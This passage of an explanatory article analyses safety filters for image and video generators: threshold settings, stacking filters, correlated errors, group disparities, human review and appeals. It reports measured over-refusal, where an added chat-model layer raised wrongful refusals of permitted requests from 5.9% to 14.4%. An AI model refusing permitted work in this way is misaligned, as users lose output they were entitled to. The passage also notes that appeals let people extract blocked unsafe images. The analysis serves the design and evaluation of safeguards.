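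OpenAI also applied stricter thresholds to videos in Sora's public Explore section. A miss there reaches many more viewers, while a false block does less harm because the creator can still keep the video. If a miss in Explore is 20 times as bad as a miss in private, and a false block is half as bad, a 2% threshold for private videos would drop to about 0.05% for Explore.

With Sora 2, OpenAI went further and tried to keep the public feed suitable for teenagers, whatever the viewer's age. That changes the rule as well as the threshold, because a video can be acceptable for an adult to make and still be correctly left out of the feed.

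Strictness can also depend on who is using the system. OpenAI gave more than 300 people early access to Sora and concluded from artists' feedback that a storytelling tool would need more flexibility in some sensitive areas than a general-purpose tool like ChatGPT. A false block may set a film-maker working on a war scene back by a day, which raises C_block and therefore the best threshold.

### What developers can adjust

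Google and Microsoft let developers who build on their models choose how strict some filters are, but the two companies' settings measure different things. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to its Gemini models, offers four levels for each type of harm, such as hate speech or sexually explicit content:

| Setting | What the filter blocks |
|---|---|
| Off | Nothing |
| Block few | Content with a high probability of being unsafe |
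| Block some | Medium or high probability |
| Block most | Low, medium or high probability |

Since Gemini 2.5, the default blocking threshold has been "Off", because Google considers the models safe enough by themselves for most uses. Developers can't turn off the protections against the worst harms, such as harm to children.

These levels depend on how likely the content is to be unsafe, not on how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, a filter might assign "The robot punched me" a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would find the second sentence worse. The cost rule requires both probability and severity, since a more harmful miss justifies blocking at a lower probability.

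Google's cloud service scores the probability and severity of harm separately for Gemini's text models. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that the default method for developers blocks content if either score reaches the chosen level, whereas the cost rule weighs one against the other. At "block only high", the filter would block something severe but very unlikely to be harmful, and allow something with a medium score on both.

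Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes three blocking levels for Imagen, an older image generator, with the middle one as the default. A separate setting controls whether images can show people of all ages, only adults or no people. Google has deprecated Imagen in favour of Gemini's image models, according to *ImagenSafetySettings interface*, a page from Google's app-building platform, Firebase. For the newer models, Google Cloud lists separate error codes for prompts and finished images in categories such as sexual content and violence. Researchers with developer access could use these codes to count output-filter blocks separately, which isn't possible in tests that only count refusals.

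Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes a system that classifies content by severity as safe, low, medium or high, and blocks everything at or above a threshold the customer chooses. Any customer can set the threshold to low, medium or high, but needs approval to turn the filters off. The default threshold is medium for text models and low for OpenAI's image generators on Microsoft's service.

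That default affects harmless pictures, because Microsoft's examples of "low" sexual content include fashion modelling, body art and nudity in artwork. A filter that blocks a fashion photograph at this setting may be working as intended. Raising the level to "medium" would let the photograph through, because the level sets how sexual an image must be to be blocked, not how confident the classifier must be. Microsoft also lists "non-sexual nudity" under "safe", so the classifier could rate a painted nude as either safe or low.

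Microsoft also seems to describe the levels backwards. It calls "low" the least restrictive setting and "high" the most restrictive, but "low" blocks content of low, medium and high severity, while "high" blocks only high-severity content. A developer who relied on this description and chose "high" for a children's app would get the weakest filter short of turning it off.

None of these guides gives an FPR or recall for any level. To find out how moving from "block some" to "block most" would change these rates, a developer has to measure them on labelled pictures like those the app will produce and split the results by the groups of people shown.

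## What happens when several filters are stacked?

An operator can also run several filters instead of adjusting the threshold of one. Under the common union rule, the system blocks an image if any filter flags it. Adding a filter this way can never increase misses or reduce false blocks. How much misses fall and false blocks rise depends on whether the filters tend to make mistakes on the same images.

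Some single filters work like a stack of filters. Stable Diffusion's checker blocks a picture that exceeds any of 17 thresholds, and a video filter may block a whole video because of one frame.

### Any filter or every filter

Suppose the filters' mistakes are independent, so one filter's verdict on a harmless image is no guide to another's. A harmless image then reaches the user only if every filter passes it, and the chances of passing multiply:

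union FPR = 1 − (1 − FPR₁) × (1 − FPR₂) × … × (1 − FPRₙ)

An unsafe image reaches the user only if every filter misses it:

union recall = 1 − FNR₁ × FNR₂ × … × FNRₙ

Five filters that each block 2% of harmless images would together block 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%.

Under an agreement rule, the system blocks an image only if all the filters flag it. The FPR is then the product of the filters' FPRs, and the recall is the product of their recalls. A majority rule lies between the two. Here are the results for independent filters that each have an FPR of 2% and a recall of 80%:

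| Rule for blocking | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 2% | 80% |
| Any of three | 5.9% | 99.2% |
| At least two of three | 0.12% | 89.6% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 51.2% |
| Any of five | 9.6% | 99.97% |

The majority rule's advantage over the single filter on both measures often doesn't hold in practice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on the same legal questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong answer. A vote among image filters would fail in the same way if most of them misjudged the same images.

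Even with independent filters, the union rule soon stops paying off. Suppose 10,000 images arrive, 100 of them unsafe, and the operator adds the five filters one at a time:

| Filter | Extra unsafe images caught | Extra harmless images blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 198 |
| Second | 16 | 194 |
| Third | 3.2 | 190 |
| Fourth | 0.6 | 186 |
| Fifth | 0.13 | 183 |

Later filters have few unsafe images left to catch, but they still check almost as many harmless images as the first filter did and can wrongly block them. By the cost rule, the fifth filter is worth adding only if a miss is more than 1,400 times as bad as a false block.

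An operator can offset the extra false blocks by raising every threshold. To keep the total FPR at 2%, each of five independent filters needs an FPR of about 0.4%. In the bell-curve model used for thresholds, each filter would then catch only 64% of unsafe images. Together, the five would catch 99.4%, compared with 83% for one filter with an FPR of 2%. If the five filters were identical, they would together catch only 64%.

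Some developers accept the false blocks. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 104 million images for training image generators. Its developers removed any image that at least one of three NSFW detectors flagged, in order to reduce misses "at the cost of some false positives". This rule removed 1.19 million images, about 1% of those checked. Many of the images rejected by the Falcon detector were only mildly unsafe or not clearly unsafe at all. Bumble's detector rejected sculptures and paintings that scored just above its threshold. Under a union rule, an image that the strictest detector flags is removed even if the others pass it. Losing an image this way matters more to a user who wanted that picture than to someone training a model on a huge collection, who can easily do without 1% of it.

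### Do real filters fail independently?

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, makes it possible to check. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from hostile prompts, and an automated grader found that 685 of them broke its policies. OpenAI then recorded whether its prompt layer, its image layer or both would have caught each one. The image layer is the output filter. The published totals imply this breakdown:

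| | Prompt layer caught | Prompt layer missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image layer caught | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Image layer missed | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

Together, the two layers caught 658 of the 685 images (96.1%) and missed 27. One layer missed 87 images and the other missed 156, so if their misses were independent, about 20 images (87 × 156 / 685) would get past both. Chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly once in 15 to 20 tries, so the excess is only weak evidence that the layers tend to miss the same images.

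OpenAI also tested a thinking mode, in which the model reasons and can use tools before it generates an image. Of 464 violating images, the image layer caught 357 and the prompt layer caught 222. If the two layers' misses were independent, about 56 images would get past both, and 58 did. These images came from repeated runs of the same prompts, so they provide less information than 464 unrelated images would.

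The two layers could plausibly err almost independently because one examines the prompt and the other examines the picture. A prompt can be harmless when the picture isn't, and the reverse. Filters that all examine the same pixels seem more likely to fail together. In the study of art by Riccio and colleagues, for example, all three nudity classifiers wrongly flagged the same 81 of the 3,173 WikiArt nudes. If each classifier had kept its actual error rate but erred independently of the others, all three would have flagged only about 7 of the same images.

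A union rule blocks an image if any one of the filters blocks it. When the filters wrongly block some of the same images, the rule blocks fewer harmless images than it would if their errors were independent. On the 143 contemporary works that platforms had removed, a union of the three classifiers would have blocked 88, compared with about 105 if they had been independent. But if the filters also miss the same harmful images, adding more filters catches few extra ones.

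Suppose 5% of unsafe images contain something that none of the filters can recognise, such as a hate symbol missing from all their training data. Five filters that each catch 80% of unsafe images would then catch at most 95% together, instead of the 99.97% they would catch if their errors were independent. The miss rate would be more than 150 times as high, and a sixth filter with the same blind spot would miss the same images. In the *Adversarial Nibbler* competition, a union of seven commercial classifiers missed 41.2% of the violent images. Seven classifiers with independent errors would do that badly only if each missed about 88% by itself.

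Engineers have known for decades that systems developed separately can still fail on the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which teams of programmers worked independently and still made correlated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee attributed such mistakes to inputs that are hard for everyone. For image filters, those might include tiny details or pictures whose meaning depends on a caption. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that researchers who combine safeguards for language models have not measured how much the safeguards' errors differ, although the benefit of combining them depends on this difference.

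The Images 2.0 test can also understate the miss rate. It classed images as violating by the consensus of ten judgements from one grader, so the 685 violating images exclude any that the grader and both layers all missed. If there were 20 such images, the miss rate would be 47 of 705, or 6.7%, instead of 3.9%. Repeating the judgement reduces the grader's random mistakes but not its consistent ones. OpenAI published only whole-system results for ChatGPT Images 2.5, so the same test of independence isn't possible.

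### Why did the image layer catch less in thinking mode?

The image layer caught 87.3% of violating images in the ordinary instant mode but only 76.9% in thinking mode. OpenAI does not explain this drop. Thinking mode generated fewer violating images (6.7% of images, compared with 22.0% in instant mode), which OpenAI attributes to training the thinking model to turn hostile requests into safe pictures.

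A likely explanation is that the thinking model avoided the blatant violations and left the subtle ones, though this is only an inference. Suppose the image layer catches 95% of blatant violations and 65% of subtle ones in either mode. If blatant images made up 74% of the violations in instant mode and 40% in thinking mode, the layer's recall would fall from 87% to 77% without any change to the layer itself.

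The prompt layer's results fit this explanation. Its recall fell further, from 77.2% to 47.8%, although OpenAI started from the same prompts in both modes. The violating images in thinking mode may therefore have come from the more innocent-looking prompts. But the thinking model also rewrites requests before generating an image, so the prompt layer may have received milder wording. Thinking mode might also produce more complicated images that are harder to judge.

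The filters' lower recall in thinking mode did not expose users to more unsafe images. In both modes, slightly under 1% of the generated images violated policy and got past both layers. An operator that compared only recall would wrongly conclude that thinking mode was less safe.

### What earlier layers leave for the last filter

When an earlier layer removes unsafe requests, the base rate at the output filter falls, and with it the filter's precision. The Images 2.0 counts show the size of the effect if the image layer has an FPR of 2%. That rate is invented, because OpenAI published none for this test. The table also assumes that the prompt layer never blocks a request that would have led to a harmless picture:

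| Images reaching the image layer | Violating | Caught | False blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant mode, no prompt layer | 685 | 598 | 49 | 92% |
| Instant mode, after the prompt layer | 156 | 129 | 49 | 73% |
| Thinking mode, no prompt layer | 464 | 357 | 130 | 73% |
| Thinking mode, after the prompt layer | 242 | 184 | 130 | 59% |

Thinking mode has more false blocks because OpenAI generated more than twice as many images for that test, and a larger share of them were harmless. Within each mode, the prompt layer lowers the image layer's precision without changing the number of false blocks. Precision would be even lower in ordinary traffic, where harmful images are far rarer.

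A filter can also have lower recall at the end of a stack than when tested alone. In instant mode, the image layer caught 87.3% of all violating images but only 82.7% of those the prompt layer had missed.

### The price of one more layer

In March 2025, OpenAI published figures for the image generator in GPT-4o with and without one layer. Prompt blocking and output blocking were always on. The extra layer was the chat model, which could refuse a request before it reached the image generator. OpenAI measured how often the system avoided producing something unsafe and how often it avoided refusing a request that its policies allowed:

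| Test prompts | Safe, without chat refusals | Safe, with them | Allowed requests not refused, without chat refusals | Allowed requests not refused, with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human red-teamers | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Generated automatically | 96.9% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Realistic scenarios | 92.9% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

On the red-teamers' prompts, adding the chat model to the other layers cut the share of unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9%, a reduction of about 36%. But wrongful refusals rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. For every 1,000 prompts of each kind, the extra layer prevented 16 unsafe results and added 85 wrongful refusals.

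The tradeoff also varied with the subject. For violent, abusive and hateful imagery, chat refusals raised the safe share from 91.4% to 95.2% on the human-written prompts, but the share of allowed requests not refused fell from 91.7% to 79.5%. For erotic content, the safe share rose by less than one percentage point, and the share of allowed requests not refused fell by about three.

On realistic prompts, both shares moved by only 0.3 points. The chat model presumably makes fewer mistakes on allowed requests that don't resemble forbidden ones, so ordinary users may be wrongly refused far less often than the red-team results suggest. The gain in safety was also small. OpenAI doesn't explain why the unsafe share was higher on realistic prompts than on hostile ones. It drew the realistic prompts from its safety categories, so they weren't a random sample of user requests.

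The comparison measures the effect of adding a layer that reads the conversation. Adding a second output filter could have different drawbacks. OpenAI did not report prompt blocking and output blocking separately.

### Gaps between groups

If five independent filters each have a false positive rate of 2% for one group and 4% for another, a system that blocks any image flagged by at least one filter will block 9.6% of the first group's harmless images and 18.5% of the second's. The gap between the groups' rates grows from 2 percentage points to almost 9, while their ratio falls slightly, from 2 to 1.9.

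Stacking filters affects misses differently. In the skin-tone model, a filter missed 5% of unsafe pictures of lighter-skinned people and 18% of those of darker-skinned people. Two independent filters with those rates would together miss 0.25% and 3.2%. The miss rate falls by more percentage points for darker-skinned people, but unsafe pictures of them become 13 times as likely to be missed as those of lighter-skinned people, up from 3.6 times with one filter.

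Real classifiers can have biases of different sizes. On the GCC photographs, all three classifiers that Leu and colleagues audited flagged women more often than men. They didn't report how often the three flagged the same picture, but their rates set limits on what a union would do:

| Harmless GCC pictures blocked | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector alone | 18.5% | 0.7% |
| Union, if the false blocks overlap as much as possible | 18.5% | 4.1% |
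| Union, if they are independent | 24.0% | 4.9% |

If the classifiers' errors are independent, blocking every image that any of them flags produces a wider gap between the false-block rates for women and men, in percentage points, than any one classifier does. But the rate for women is only about five times the rate for men, compared with 28 times for LAION's detector alone, because Stable Diffusion's checker adds many false blocks of men. The ratio alone is a misleading measure of fairness here, because stacking blocks more harmless pictures of both women and men.

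Flagging an image only when the classifiers agree would remove mistakes that just one of them makes, such as the sausages and doughnuts that Stable Diffusion's checker flagged, but not mistakes they share. The heat maps for all three classifiers highlighted women's faces, so if one wrongly flagged a picture because of a woman's face, the other two could easily flag it too.

Testing each filter separately for equal treatment can miss unequal treatment by the combined system, as *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) showed for classifiers in general. Suppose two filters each have an FPR of 2% for women and 2% for men. If they wrongly flag the same pictures of men but different pictures of women, a system that blocks whatever either filter flags will block 2% of harmless pictures of men and 4% of those of women.

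Stacking filters can also even out disparities between groups. If one filter wrongly blocks 3% of harmless images of women and 1% of those of men, and an independent filter has the opposite rates, together they wrongly block about 4% for each group. Such pairings may be practical, since vision-language models differ in whether they are stricter with women or men. But both groups then have more harmless images blocked than they would with either filter alone. Dwork and Ilvento also warn that a system can satisfy tests for race and gender separately and still treat a subgroup unfairly, so an audit should include combinations such as darker-skinned women.

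### A second look by a stronger model

A second filter can reduce false blocks by rechecking the images that the first one flagged and releasing those it classifies as harmless. This is an agreement rule, since an image is blocked only if both filters flag it, but the second filter has to check only a small share of the traffic.

The bell-curve filter shows why this can work. At a threshold of 1.5, it catches 93.3% of unsafe images and wrongly blocks 661 of 9,900 harmless ones. At a threshold of 1, it catches 97.7% but wrongly flags 1,571. Suppose the operator uses the lower threshold and sends every flagged image to a stronger model, which blocks 95% of the unsafe ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Together, the two filters catch 92.8% of unsafe images, almost as many as the first filter alone at 1.5, but block only 157 harmless ones. The stronger model has to check about 1,670 of the 10,000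 images.

These numbers assume that the stronger model's mistakes are independent of the filter's. The harmless images that reach the stronger model are the ones the filter has already misjudged, so it may well do worse on them than on harmless images in general. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that when groups of three medical models made high-risk errors, all three often gave the same wrong answer. If the filter and the stronger model had learned from similar data, their agreement would be weak evidence that a block was correct.

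TikTok uses a lightweight first stage to avoid running a large model on every uploaded video. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a "router" that compares each new video's embedding with those of known high-risk videos. It removes 97.5% of the traffic, and a vision-language model judges the rest. This takes 1.5% of the compute needed to run the larger model on everything. In a live experiment on 12 types of violation, the system took action on 41% more videos, and its precision rose by 19%. The router did not increase the delay.

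The larger model can't correct the router's misses because it receives only the videos that the router selects. If each stage catches 90% of the violations it receives, the two together catch 81%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the risk of missed videos but don't publish the router's recall. They also drew their offline test set from the videos that the router had selected, so the test couldn't measure how many violations the router missed. TikTok can remove a video after publication, whereas an image generator's filter has to block a picture before the user sees it.

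Speed and cost limit how many images an operator can send to the strongest models. *GMP* (2026), a test of models as content moderators, found that systems such as GPT-5 were among the most accurate but could be too slow and expensive for real-time use. Cheaper models could handle most routine cases, leaving the expensive ones for images that are flagged or score close to the threshold.

### Human reviewers

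Human review can be very accurate, at a price. Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, compared professional reviewers with six vision-language models on 1,500 social media videos. The task was to find content that some advertisers avoid, such as alcohol, military conflict or videos for children:

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | Cost for 1,500 videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | $974 |
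| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 98% | $56 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 83% | $419 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92% | 85% | $25 |

Human review cost about 65 cents a video, and the cheapest model cost less than 2 cents. The models were judged against the reviewers' own labels, with corrections from a senior colleague who checked a sample, so the accuracy comparison favours the reviewers. The models are also old, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

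People and models sometimes failed on different videos, which is the most useful finding for stacking filters. All six models wrongly flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, but the human reviewer did not. The reviewer missed a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, which all six models correctly flagged under death and injury. Adding a human reviewer to the models would have corrected the error on the caffeine video, which a seventh model might have repeated.

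These are single examples, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that we have to measure whether a particular person's errors are independent of a particular machine's. The way a company organises the review can also destroy that independence. For instance, a reviewer who sees the filter's verdict first may go along with it.

Levi and colleagues suggest having a model check videos first and people review the ones it flags. Gemini 2.0 Flash's results imply that it would have sent about 960 of the 1,500 videos to people. At the same cost per video, the total would have been about $680 instead of $974. If the model's errors and the reviewers' errors were independent, recall would have been 95%. The saving would be larger in ordinary traffic, where far fewer than half the videos contain something risky.

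People could not check every block by a large image generator, though. If OpenAI's tools wrongly blocked 0.1% of the 4 billion images they make each week, reviewing one week's false blocks at ten seconds per image would take about 11,000 hours, or full-time work for nearly 280 people. Reviewers would also have to look at the correct blocks, and viewing disturbing material can harm their mental health.

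### Appeals

Appeals would limit human review to the blocks that users dispute. If users disputed 1% of those 4 million weekly false blocks, the same reviewers would need about 110 hours, plus time for appeals against correct blocks. An operator could also send appeals to a stronger model first, which would take seconds.

OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4o image generation and ChatGPT Images 2.0 describe no way to appeal a blocked image. The GPT-4o card mentions that people can report abuse through the help center, which addresses harmful images the filters missed but not images they wrongly blocked. Without figures on appeals, nobody outside the company can tell how many blocks a second review would reverse.

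Appeals suit social media better than image generation. The Brazilian user whose breast cancer post Instagram removed knew what the post contained, but someone whose generated picture never appeared can't judge whether an appeal is justified. Trying a different prompt is also usually quicker than appealing.

Appeals also give people with bad intentions another chance to get unsafe pictures. If a reviewer wrongly releases 5% of unsafe pictures, and its decisions are independent, someone who appeals ten correct blocks has a 40% chance of getting at least one picture released. An operator could refuse appeals for the most serious categories, such as sexual images of real people, but then pictures wrongly blocked in those categories would stay blocked.

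Appeals may also help some groups more than others. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 4% of harmless pictures of women and 2% of harmless pictures of men, and reviewers reverse every false block that users dispute. If users dispute a tenth of the false blocks for women and half of those for men, the final rates are 3.6% for women and 1% for men. The rate for women would then be 3.6 times the rate for men, up from twice, even though the reviewers made no mistakes.
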